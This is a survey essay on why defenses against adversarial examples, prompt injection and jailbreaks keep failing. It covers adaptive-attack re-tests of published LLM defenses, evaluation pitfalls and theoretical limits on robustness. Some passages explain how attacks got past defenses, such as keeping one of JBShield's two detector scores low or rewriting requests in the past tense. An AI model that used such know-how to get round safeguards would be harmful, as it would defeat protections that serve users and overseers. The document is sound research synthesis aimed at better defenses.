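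The competition and the automated search overlapped in 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario. This compares many people with a single run of a program, and Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would have helped the search considerably. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The 100% success rate therefore required many people, but a system open to the public may well face many attackers too.

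The competition also produced a little evidence on whether the defenses made attackers work harder. For each defense, participants attacked the same scenario with and without it. Spotlighting showed no consistent benefit, and on four of the six models a larger share of submissions succeeded with it. MELON lowered the success rate on five of the six models, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%. These percentages are rough because each defense was tried on only one scenario, and because participants kept resubmitting shortened versions of attacks that already worked, since the shortest won a prize. Still, MELON seems to have slowed attackers, though it did not stop them.

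### How far the twelve results reach

The figures in the table cannot be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues followed each designer's own test where they could, and those tests define a successful attack differently. For example, an attack on StruQ only has to make the model print a phrase, while an attack on MELON has to make it take an action. The researchers warn against comparing robustness across defenses. They also did not choose the twelve defenses at random, so the results cannot be used to estimate the failure rate of language-model defenses in general.

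The researchers also deliberately gave their attacks ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defense works at all, not how much computing it takes to defeat. In their view, a defense that can be broken by a day of computing on a cluster of processors is not secure. A company that mainly faces casual misuse might reasonably disagree, since the number of attempts matters to it. In the scenarios where the search succeeded, it typically needed 13 queries to find its first success against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14 with Spotlighting, 30 with Protect AI and 46 with PIGuard. PIGuard therefore more than tripled the number of queries, but a program can send 46 about as easily as 13.

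The choice of underlying model sometimes mattered more than the choice of defense. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and no added defense, the fixed attack never worked and the search succeeded in 75% of cases. Adding Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate to 47%, and PIGuard reduced it to 49%. These figures do not fully support Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompting defenses add no robustness. But success varied a lot from run to run, and they expect that a larger budget would defeat this model too.

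Nasr and colleagues did not test plan-then-execute systems, such as CaMeL, because their attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. In these systems, the model decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted material, so a planted instruction cannot add a new action. The researchers note that such systems suit only a limited set of tasks. An assistant cannot plan ahead, for example, if the user has asked it to do whatever the next e-mail says. The omission is reasonable for a study of model-based defenses, but the twelve defenses tested did not include the most promising candidates.

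### Re-tests up to 2026

Before the October 2025 study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) had also found failures across a group of eight published defenses against prompt injection. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), adaptive attacks bypassed all eight, with success rates above 50%.

In May 2026, Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, re-tested a defense that looks for jailbreaks in a model's internal activity. JBShield computes two scores for each prompt, one for how closely the activity resembles that of harmful requests and one for how closely it resembles that of known jailbreaks. It raises an alarm only if both scores pass their thresholds:

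s_toxic ≥ T_toxic and s_jailbreak ≥ T_jailbreak.

A prompt that keeps either score low therefore escapes detection. The designers had reported a 0% attack success rate even against attacks meant to manipulate both scores, but they did not describe those attacks in detail or release the code. In their best setting against the detector, Derya and Sunar's search produced a candidate attack for 88 of 100 prompts, and 53.4% of those 88 succeeded, or about 47 of the original 100. Against a second component of JBShield, which alters the model's internal activity to restore refusal, their success rate was up to 30.7%.

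Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that examines several layers of the model at once and flags any prompt whose pattern of activity is unusual. When they attacked it with full knowledge of its design, their best attempt succeeded 7% of the time and required 13 times as much computation. This is a promising result from people who had just broken a similar defense, but they tested their own design on one small model, and nobody outside the team had yet tried to break it. They also acknowledge that others have already bypassed detectors that use the same statistical method on a model's raw activity.

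Other re-tests from 2026 found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks than Nasr and colleagues found in 2025. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each of several defenses. On one small model, the average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Weaker attacks, stronger defenses or different models could each explain the smaller gaps, and the averages cannot show which does.

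Some designers have begun to publish less flattering figures for their own defenses. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a jailbreak defense that adjusts selected parts of a model, and tests it and two rival defenses with adaptive attacks. It rejected 85% of the attacks on average, compared with 79% and 66% for the rivals. A claim of 85% is more modest than one of nearly 100%, but a stronger attack could still lower it.

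### Checks outside the model

The defenses that have held up in recent re-tests do not rely on a language model to recognise an attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense configurations against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defense that held was ordinary software that checked each answer before the user saw it, and it let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Software can do this because the defender knows exactly what the secret is. No comparable check exists for whether an answer is harmful, so the result does not apply to jailbreaks.

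Progent applies the same principle to actions. It checks each action a model tries to take against explicit rules and blocks those the rules do not allow. A planted instruction may still mislead the model, but the model cannot carry it out. Its designers reported that Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues, who work at a small security company, repeated the test with a different model and found that the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack aimed at Progent itself, which succeeded 2.6% of the time.

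Progent is a rare published defense that held when outsiders attacked it. But the attack did slightly worse than the fixed attacks it was supposed to improve on, which suggests that it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues used one hand-written template against one small model, and they say their result is consistent with such defenses being harder to beat but does not establish it. They also point out that designers have validated this class of defenses mainly on fixed benchmarks, which is how the twelve defenses of 2025 had earned their reputations.

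No independent team has yet tested CaMeL with the kind of sustained, varied attacks used on the model-based defenses. CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and that no injection succeeded within their threat model. They also showed that information can leak through side channels, indirect routes that its rules do not cover.

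### From publication to break

Some defenses lasted only weeks. The paper on circuit breakers appeared in June 2024, and by July another team had reported attacking the defense with a 100% success rate, as Derya and Sunar recount. That team made three changes to an attack from the designers' evaluation. The attack alters the model's internal representation of the input, which a chatbot's users cannot do, but in August Scale AI's testers got past the same defense through conversation alone. Two other defenses, LAT and DERTA, appeared in July 2024, and the same testers had got past both by the end of August.

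By October 2025, the defenses in that year's study had been public for widely varying lengths of time. MetaSecAlign had been out for about three months, Data Sentinel for about five, Spotlighting for 19 (since March 2024) and StruQ for 20 (since February 2024), though others had defeated StruQ in the meantime. How long a defense lasts depends mostly on when somebody competent tries to break it, so a long interval is not a sign of strength.

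## Did the defenses fail because they were badly tested?

The view that the defenses were badly tested rests on the claims that designers could have noticed before publishing that their attacks were too weak, and that reviewers and conferences accepted the results anyway. The evidence for both claims is good, but it shows less about whether robustness is achievable than it first seems to.

### Signs of a weak attack

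Some results cannot come from a competent attack, whatever the defense. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues listed five as signs of gradient masking, the general term for a defense that leaves an attacker without useful gradients:

- **A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps.** Many steps should do at least as well as one, so the longer attack has probably got stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.** The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and more. If the extra knowledge makes the attack worse, the gradients are misleading.
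- **An attack with no limit on the change still fails.** Such an attacker could replace the whole picture, so accuracy should fall to zero.
- **Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.** Trying 100,000 random changes should not beat a directed search.
- **Raising the limit does not help the attacker.** Every change allowed under a small limit is also allowed under a larger one, so success should rise.

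These checks take little effort. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" ran all of them on adversarial training, one of the two defenses whose claims survived the 2018 study.

The check on unlimited changes has an exact counterpart for MNIST, whose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). No value is more than 0.5 away from the middle of the scale:

|x_i − 0.5| ≤ 0.5 for every i.

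An attacker who may change each pixel by up to ε = 0.5 can turn any digit into the same grey square. The classifier has to give that square some label, say "3", which is right only for the threes. With ten classes of roughly equal size, robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 cannot exceed about 10%.

In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) applied this argument to a defense accepted by a leading computer-security conference. Its designers had claimed more than 60% accuracy at ε = 0.5. They had also reported 94% accuracy under attack and only 83% without one, which they attributed to the defense removing noise from the images. Carlini replied that an attacker would do better to leave the images alone, so the attacks in the paper were weaker than no attack. He changed one line of the evaluation code and accuracy fell to 0%. The designers revised the defense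 twice, and each time another one-line change broke it.

A paper at the same conference a year earlier had claimed that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by up to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reader could have rejected both claims without running any code.

### Planting an adversarial example

Most weak evaluations are harder to spot. The binarization test of Zimmermann and colleagues can expose them by planting an adversarial example and checking whether the designers' own attack finds it. For each photograph, the tester does the following:

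1. Make many randomly altered copies of the photograph, some well inside the limit ε and at least one exactly at the limit.
2. Run the copies through the defended network, but stop before the last layer and record the activity there.
3. Train a new last layer to answer 0 for the original and the inner copies, and 1 for the copies at the limit. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the photograph.
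4. Attach the new layer to the otherwise unchanged network. The result is a two-class model that labels the original 0 and labels at least one permitted alteration 1, so an adversarial example certainly exists.
5. Run the designers' attack on this model and record whether it succeeds.
6. Run a random search with about the same number of tries, to see how hard the task was.

In symbols, if f* is the defended network without its last layer and g is the new layer, the attack faces

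h(x) = g(f*(x)).

Only g differs from the original defense, so whatever hindered the attack before should hinder it again. The test score is the share of photographs on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, and the original attacks on eleven of them failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven. The other two had no known break, so their low scores served as a prediction that better attacks would break them. One scored 0.04, meaning that the attack missed the planted example on 96% of the photographs, because a programming error let part of the network keep adjusting itself during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the error and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0 and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.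 The other defense was a detector, which its designers had tested with an attack that ignored it. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the planted-task test. In one, the attack was directed away from the label the classifier predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The planted task contains no misclassified images, so it could not expose this error. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the task was too easy to be informative. A low score also doesn't mean that an attack is useless. Four attacks that broke their defenses scored below 0.95, probably because stronger attacks exist.

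### Watching the attack fail

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, monitored the attack as it ran. They defined six alarms:

- The gradient is zero or the computer cannot calculate it.
- The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, between almost identical images.
- The attack finds an adversarial example but goes on to return a later image that is harmless.
- The loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps.
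- The attack fools a simplified copy of the defense but not the real one.
- The attack fails even with no limit on the change.

The four most widely used software libraries for such attacks had a flaw that made them discard successes, so careful designers could have made this mistake without knowing it.

Pintor and colleagues re-examined seven defenses and repaired whatever had set off the alarms. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images per defense.

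| Defense | Main fault in the original attack | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients too unstable to compute | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Erratic loss, discarded successes | 67% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Ignored the defense's randomness | 32% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | Only 10 steps | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | Steps too small to make progress | 77% | 1% |
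| JPEG compression | Aimed at the undefended model | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Stopped early or got trapped in the "reject" class | 75% | 3% |

All seven original evaluations set off at least one alarm, while two sound evaluations, of an undefended classifier and an adversarially trained one, set off none. After the repairs, k-Winners-Take-All still set off two alarms, which suggests that a better attack could push its accuracy under attack below 9%. As with any software test, an evaluation that sets off no alarms may still have faults that the alarms weren't designed to detect.

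Both teams mostly chose defenses that others had already broken, so their results don't show how many mistakes the tools would catch in new work. The two breaks that the binarization test predicted are the best evidence that it would catch some. Both tools also came too late to help the designers whose work they showed to be flawed, but simpler checks would often have been enough. For five of the seven defenses in the table, the original attack failed on some images even when it could change them without limit, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues had published in 2018.

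### How the papers got through review

In 2020 Carlini partly blamed the way conferences work. Each of three leading machine-learning conferences had recently received 50 to 100 papers proposing defenses, and few reviewers could tell a strong attack from a weak one. If a conference received 75 flawed defenses and its reviewers caught 95% of them, it would still publish nearly four, and three such conferences would together publish about eleven.

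Designers had little reason to find the flaws themselves. Someone who spends six months building a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish, because conferences rarely accept negative results. Carlini doesn't think anyone set out to run a bad test, but a strong attack takes time to develop, and nobody required one.

Reviewers also seemed to want a defense that worked under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy, and Carlini saw good papers with narrower claims rejected. This preference favours weak tests, because if two defenses are equally robust, the one with the weaker test will appear more accurate.

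Checking a defense after publication is slow. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defenses as evaluating them, according to Carlini and colleagues. In the 2024 case, Carlini e-mailed the designers six times in six weeks for details of their second revision, then appealed to the conference's chairs, and received the code only after publishing his criticism. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that critics should not have to produce working adversarial examples. They think a flaw in the evaluation should be enough to reject a claim of robustness, just as an error on one line is enough to reject a mathematical proof.

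This account of the incentives comes mainly from one researcher, Carlini, though he has broken more than 30 published defenses. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes. A shortage of experts explains the failures of 2020 better than those of 2024, by which time Carlini thought that hundreds or even thousands of people could break such defenses. He said he didn't know why papers proposing them kept appearing, but guessed that people still don't realise how hard it is to defend a classifier.

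### Would better testing have been enough?

If defenses had failed only because designers didn't know how to test them, published guidance should have helped. By February 2019, Carlini and colleagues had written a long checklist. They advised designers to check that doubling the number of attack steps did not raise the attack's success rate, and to raise the limit on how much an input could be changed until the attack always succeeded. Designers were also supposed to try attacks that use no gradients, average over any randomness, and release their code and trained models. Once the defense was finished, they were supposed to try as hard as they could to defeat it themselves.

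The thirteen defenses re-tested in 2020 nevertheless failed through familiar mistakes. Pintor and colleagues write that all thirteen appeared after the checklist, but Carlini says only that they came from the previous two years, so some may predate it. The papers from 2023 and 2024 are clearer evidence that researchers did not follow guidance, because Carlini and his co-authors had already published the grey-square argument twice.

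Ignored guidance fits Carlini's account of incentives, but it is only part of the explanation. Most of the thirteen teams knew about the problem and had tried and failed to break their own defenses. They lacked the skill to do so, and better rules would not have changed that. Their weak testing seems to reflect the difficulty of making models robust more than carelessness.

Checklists can also create false confidence. Carlini and colleagues warned that theirs was neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a useless defense could probably satisfy all of it. Athalye and colleagues had said that their five signs might not cover every case. Designers still began to treat the absence of those signs as proof that a defense did not depend on masked gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight examples.

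One of the eight papers proposed Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network. The paper reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues tested the defense on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Under an ordinary ten-step attack, one version of the noise appeared to raise accuracy from 50.94% to 60.60%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy fell to 44.50%. The noise had therefore lowered accuracy under attack by about six points. This kind of averaging is on the 2019 checklist but is not among the five signs.

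A bad test leaves a defense's robustness unknown, and it does not show that a better defense was within reach. Researchers later repaired the tests for many of these defenses, and no defense in the table above kept more than 9% accuracy under the new tests. Better testing would have kept these defenses from being published as successes, but it would not have made the classifiers robust.

Bad testing may still have delayed the discovery of defenses that work. When reported accuracy has little to do with robustness, researchers cannot tell which ideas deserve further work. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the past decade's lack of progress to a focus on benchmark scores at the expense of rigorous evaluation, which it says produced improvised defenses that later work could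 not build on.

If the defenses failed because they were badly tested, past results understate what the same effort could achieve with reliable measurement. This explanation is plausible, but we can't confirm it from the broken defenses. We would need to see whether defenses improved in the parts of the field where measurement was reliable.

### Are language models harder to test?

Rando and colleagues first published their 2025 position paper as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. The version for a 2026 conference has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They describe several obstacles to a sound test besides the lack of a small ε and of a formal definition of harm.

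One problem with the tests is that some use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If a defense filters answers with a model similar to the judge, the two tend to miss the same harmful answers, and the defense can get a nearly perfect score without being effective. Attackers may also be able to fool the judge.

Closed models cause a different problem. Companies change them without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment. If an attack stops working, outsiders cannot tell whether the model has become more robust or the company has added a filter.

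Evaluators also have to measure how much a defense reduces a model's usefulness, because a model can be perfectly safe by refusing every request. No single accuracy figure measures how well a general-purpose assistant still works once a defense is added.

Testing is harder still for models that are supposed to stay safe after an attacker retrains them. The evaluator has to search over changes to the model's parameters as well as its input, and there are often a thousand times as many parameters as input values. The attack also has more settings that the evaluator can get wrong.

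Schwinn and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions, and they add that some of the old warning signs of a flawed evaluation no longer work. An attack that can change an image without limit should always fool a classifier, so a failure suggests that the test is flawed. Jailbreaks have no such limit to begin with, and automated ones often fail even against models with no added defense. The same check would therefore flag many evaluations, whether or not they were sound.

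They also doubted that outsiders would keep breaking published defenses as they had for images, because each attempt now takes much more computation and human effort. That prediction has not held so far. Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve defenses eight months later, and other teams published re-tests in 2026.

Schwinn and colleagues propose that researchers study smaller questions with clear answers. An evaluator could test whether an attack makes a model produce slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Or a developer could train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. A successful input is then certain to exist, so an attack that cannot find one is too weak. The binarization test relies on the same principle. Rando and colleagues also favour well-defined problems for work meant to advance scientific understanding, but they accept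 looser demonstrations when the aim is to expose an immediate danger.

However, a simplified test can miss what matters in practice. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that people, not automated attacks, discovered that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models. A deployed product also surrounds its model with filters and monitoring, which a test of the model alone leaves out. Some researchers therefore see the messier problems as a sign that the field has matured, moving from toy problems to real ones.

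Defenders of language models can also filter requests and answers by their meaning, an option that defenders of image classifiers did not have. Schwinn and colleagues cite strong results from such filters. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack than their predecessors. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but they see little improvement against the strongest ones and doubt that current tests are good enough to measure progress.

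## Is robustness hard in principle?

Better tests would show how robust a given model is, but only a proof could show that no model can be robust. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four mutually exclusive explanations for why every known classifier is vulnerable:

- No robust classifier exists.
- Finding one takes too much training data.
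- The data would be enough, but the computation takes too long.
- Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

If the last explanation is right, better research could solve the problem. Under any of the other three, many of the broken defenses would have failed however well their designers had tested them. Researchers have proved theorems supporting those three, but each theorem makes assumptions about the data that photographs and prompts may not satisfy.

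### Geometry

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, studied the artificial task of deciding which of two spheres a point in n dimensions lies on. The spheres have the same centre, and their radii are 1 and 1.3. A small network trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. But a gradient search along the inner sphere found points that the network misclassified, on average 0.18 away from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

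Let p be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier labels correctly, and E the region it gets wrong. For any classifier with p of at least 0.5, the average distance from a random point to the nearest mistake satisfies

d(E) ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(p) / √n).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, and O omits a constant factor. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how compact a region of a given size can be. Mistakes that cover a given share of the sphere are farthest from the other points when they form a single round cap. But almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near the equator relative to the cap's center, wherever that center is, so even a cap covering 1% of the surface is close to most points.

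With the constant set to 1, as in the curve Gilmer and colleagues plot, a classifier with a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions has an average distance from a point to the nearest mistake of at most about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises this limit only to about 0.21.

The theorem assumes that the classifier makes some mistakes and that the data cover the sphere evenly. A classifier with no mistakes has no adversarial examples, and one is easy to build for this task because, as Bubeck and colleagues point out, it only has to measure each point's distance from the centre. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a more general method that also solves the task almost perfectly.

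Handwritten digits do not cover a sphere evenly. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of MNIST digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network misclassified 0.7% of digits, and its nearest mistakes were only 1.3 away on average. The geometry of MNIST would therefore allow mistakes to be about five times as far away at a similar error rate. They conclude that even if a similar theorem held for real images, it would mean that robustness requires fewer errors, not that it is impossible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, also expresses doubt that this geometry alone explains practical adversarial examples.

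Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to images. An image with n values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Let U be the highest density that a class of images reaches anywhere in the cube. If the class fills the cube evenly, U is 1, and if its images crowd into a small part, U is large. Suppose the classifier gives this class's label to at most half of the cube. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within straight-line distance ε, with probability at least

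1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

For U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.97%. A change of 1 is small in a cube with the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 photograph, where opposite corners are 55 apart.

The result depends heavily on U. If the images of a class fill only half the range of each value, they occupy 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U is 2³⁰⁷² and the bound is uninformative until ε exceeds about 18. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per value allows a total distance of at most 1.74. Real images are likely to be even more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The bound is also weak when the limit applies to each value separately. With a limit of 8/255, it gives a negative probability even for U = 1.

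Shafahi and colleagues also showed that having more pixels does not in itself make images more vulnerable. Replacing each pixel of a digit image with a b × b block of identical pixels multiplies the distances between images by b, and it multiplies the change needed to fool the best possible classifier by the same factor. CIFAR-10 photographs have about as many values as digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, yet classifiers trained on the photographs were much easier to fool, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the photographs' greater complexity. They call the question in their title ill-posed, because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

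*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) gives a newer geometric proof with an even narrower scope. It covers networks of any constant depth, but only with random weights, which training would change.

### Accuracy against robustness

A robust classifier might exist but have to be less accurate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for a task with two labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label with probability p, and d weak features. Each weak feature is the label multiplied by a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the noise mostly cancels out when a classifier averages all d of them. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of the average matches the label more than 99%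 of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06 in this case, can make the weak features point to the wrong label. Against this attacker,

if standard accuracy ≥ 1 − δ, then robust accuracy ≤ δp / (1 − p).

For p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the ceiling is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 0.19, so a classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

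The strong feature is wrong in 5% of ordinary inputs. The classifier misclassifies at most 1% of ordinary inputs, so it can be wrong on at most a fifth of that 5%, and on the rest it must follow the weak features. The attacker reverses the weak features in the other 95% of inputs, which makes them look exactly like the inputs where the strong feature is wrong. The classifier still follows the weak features at least four times out of five, but they now point to the wrong label, so it is right on at most a fifth of the 95%, or 19% of all inputs. In the remaining 5%, every feature now points to the wrong label, so these inputs cannot raise the 19% maximum.

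A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. Lowering ordinary accuracy from 99% to 95% therefore raises the upper bound on robust accuracy from 19% to 95%.

The theorem relies on an attacker who can make the weak features of one class look like those of the other. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the resulting inputs are not proper adversarial examples under its definition. If every feature of an input indicates the other class, the input is more likely to belong to that class, and a classifier that assigns it there is not obviously wrong.

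*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tested whether real images overlap like this. For each image in four datasets, they found the closest training image with a different label. The distance in the table is the largest difference between the two images in any single pixel value. The figures for SVHN, a set of house-number images, and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images from the training data.

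| Dataset | Closest training images with different labels | Closest test and training images with different labels | Usual attack limit | Smaller distance ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

Yang and colleagues proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate even when an attacker can change each input by up to r. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. After a change of at most r, the input is still within r of its own class and at least r from any other. If the class separation measured in CIFAR-10 held for every possible photograph, r would be about 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on an attacker's changes.

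But the theorem covers all possible members of a class, while the measurements cover only a sample. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, note that random points on a high-dimensional sphere are usually far apart, so a smooth function can fit them with any labels. The separation in the table is therefore weak evidence about unseen images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect robustness beyond the samples. They do show that these datasets, at the usual limits, lack the overlap that the proof by Tsipras and colleagues requires.

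### The argument from human vision

Human vision seems to show that a robust classifier can exist. Bubeck and colleagues cite it against the view that none does, since people appear to classify images robustly with a low but nonzero error rate.

Human vision is weaker evidence than it seems that machine learning models can be made robust. Researchers usually limit perturbations to changes so small that people barely notice them, so people withstand them almost by definition. Nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so people have never faced a white-box attack. Tsipras and colleagues add that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. If so, human vision may be an example of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness rather than a counterexample. Even perfectly robust human vision would not show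 that current training methods can produce a robust network.

### The need for data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes of inputs that scatter around opposite averages, θ and −θ, in d dimensions. The coordinates of θ are about 1 in size, and the random noise in each coordinate is of order d^(1/4). One labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with an error rate of at most 1%. If an attacker can change each coordinate by a small constant ε, the number of examples required, n, satisfies

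c₁ · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c₂ · ε²√d,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. With fewer examples than the lower limit, no learning algorithm does noticeably better than guessing under attack.

A rough calculation explains the √d. A classifier that learns from one example has weights that are mostly noise. On an ordinary input, the noise in different coordinates largely cancels out. But an attacker can push each coordinate in the direction that does the most damage, and the effects add up to about ε · d · d^(1/4), compared with a useful signal of about d. Averaging n examples reduces the noise by a factor of √n. The signal therefore exceeds the attack's effect once ε · d^(1/4) / √n is small enough, which takes a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, so a hundred times as many dimensions require about ten times as many examples.

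The number of examples needed for robustness depends on the shape of the noise. In a second model, every coordinate is either +1 or −1, much as nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But if the classifier first rounds each value to +1 or −1, the rounding removes the attacker's small changes, and one example is again enough.

Bubeck and colleagues argue that a shortage of data is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Suppose that one of N candidate classifiers has an error rate of at most a under attack. To find one with an error rate of at most a + b, a learner needs a number of examples proportional to

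((a + b) / b²) · log N.

The number of examples needed stays manageable even with an exponentially large set of candidates, because it grows only with the logarithm of N, the number of candidates. For the task that Schmidt and colleagues studied, this method needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d, the dimension of the data.

Robust training on real photographs shows signs of too little data. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network that correctly classified nearly all its CIFAR-10 training images under attack but only 47% of test images, a gap of about 50 points. Yang and colleagues tried to narrow such gaps with dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of a network during training. For one training method, dropout cut the gap from 43 to 26 points, mostly by lowering accuracy on the training images. Robust accuracy on test images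 rose only from 49% to 52%.

### The cost of computation

The learning method that needs so few examples may have to check every candidate classifier, which can take exponentially long. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task on which no statistical-query algorithm can avoid exponential running time. Statistical-query algorithms are a large family that learn from averages over the data rather than from individual examples. They include stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks.

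For any sizes M and ε, however large M is and however small ε is, they prove that there is a two-class task in d dimensions with the following properties:

- An efficient algorithm can learn to classify ordinary inputs.
- A moderate number of examples, polynomial in d, contains enough information to find a classifier that withstands changes of size M.
- A statistical-query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find a classifier that withstands changes of even size ε.

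The construction hides the robust difference between the classes in a few randomly chosen directions. The classes are far apart along those directions, but many of their statistical averages match those of random noise. An algorithm that relies on averages therefore gets almost no information about which directions separate the classes.

In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) strengthened the result. They constructed a task that some classifier can solve even when the changes to the inputs are about as large as the inputs themselves, and proved that learning the task is hard under a standard cryptographic assumption.

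These theorems show that robust learning can be far harder than ordinary learning. But the researchers designed the tasks to be hard, and neither proof shows that classifying photographs is hard for the same reason. Computational difficulty could also help the defender. Shafahi and colleagues point out that adversarial examples may exist but take too long to find.

### The size of the model

Bubeck and Sellke proved a lower bound on the size of a robust model. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, Lip(f), the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A smaller constant means a smoother and more robust function. Suppose that a model with P parameters fits n examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise in their labels would justify. Then, up to logarithmic factors,

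Lip(f) ≥ c · √(nd / P),

where c depends on the noise and on how closely the model fits. About n parameters are enough to fit the examples, but the Lipschitz constant is then at least of order √d. To keep it constant, the model needs about nd parameters, d times as many.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. The images have 784 pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways, so Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150. Under the law, a robust model would then need about one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas robustly trained networks in 2021 had 0.1 to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke describe these comparisons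 as highly speculative.

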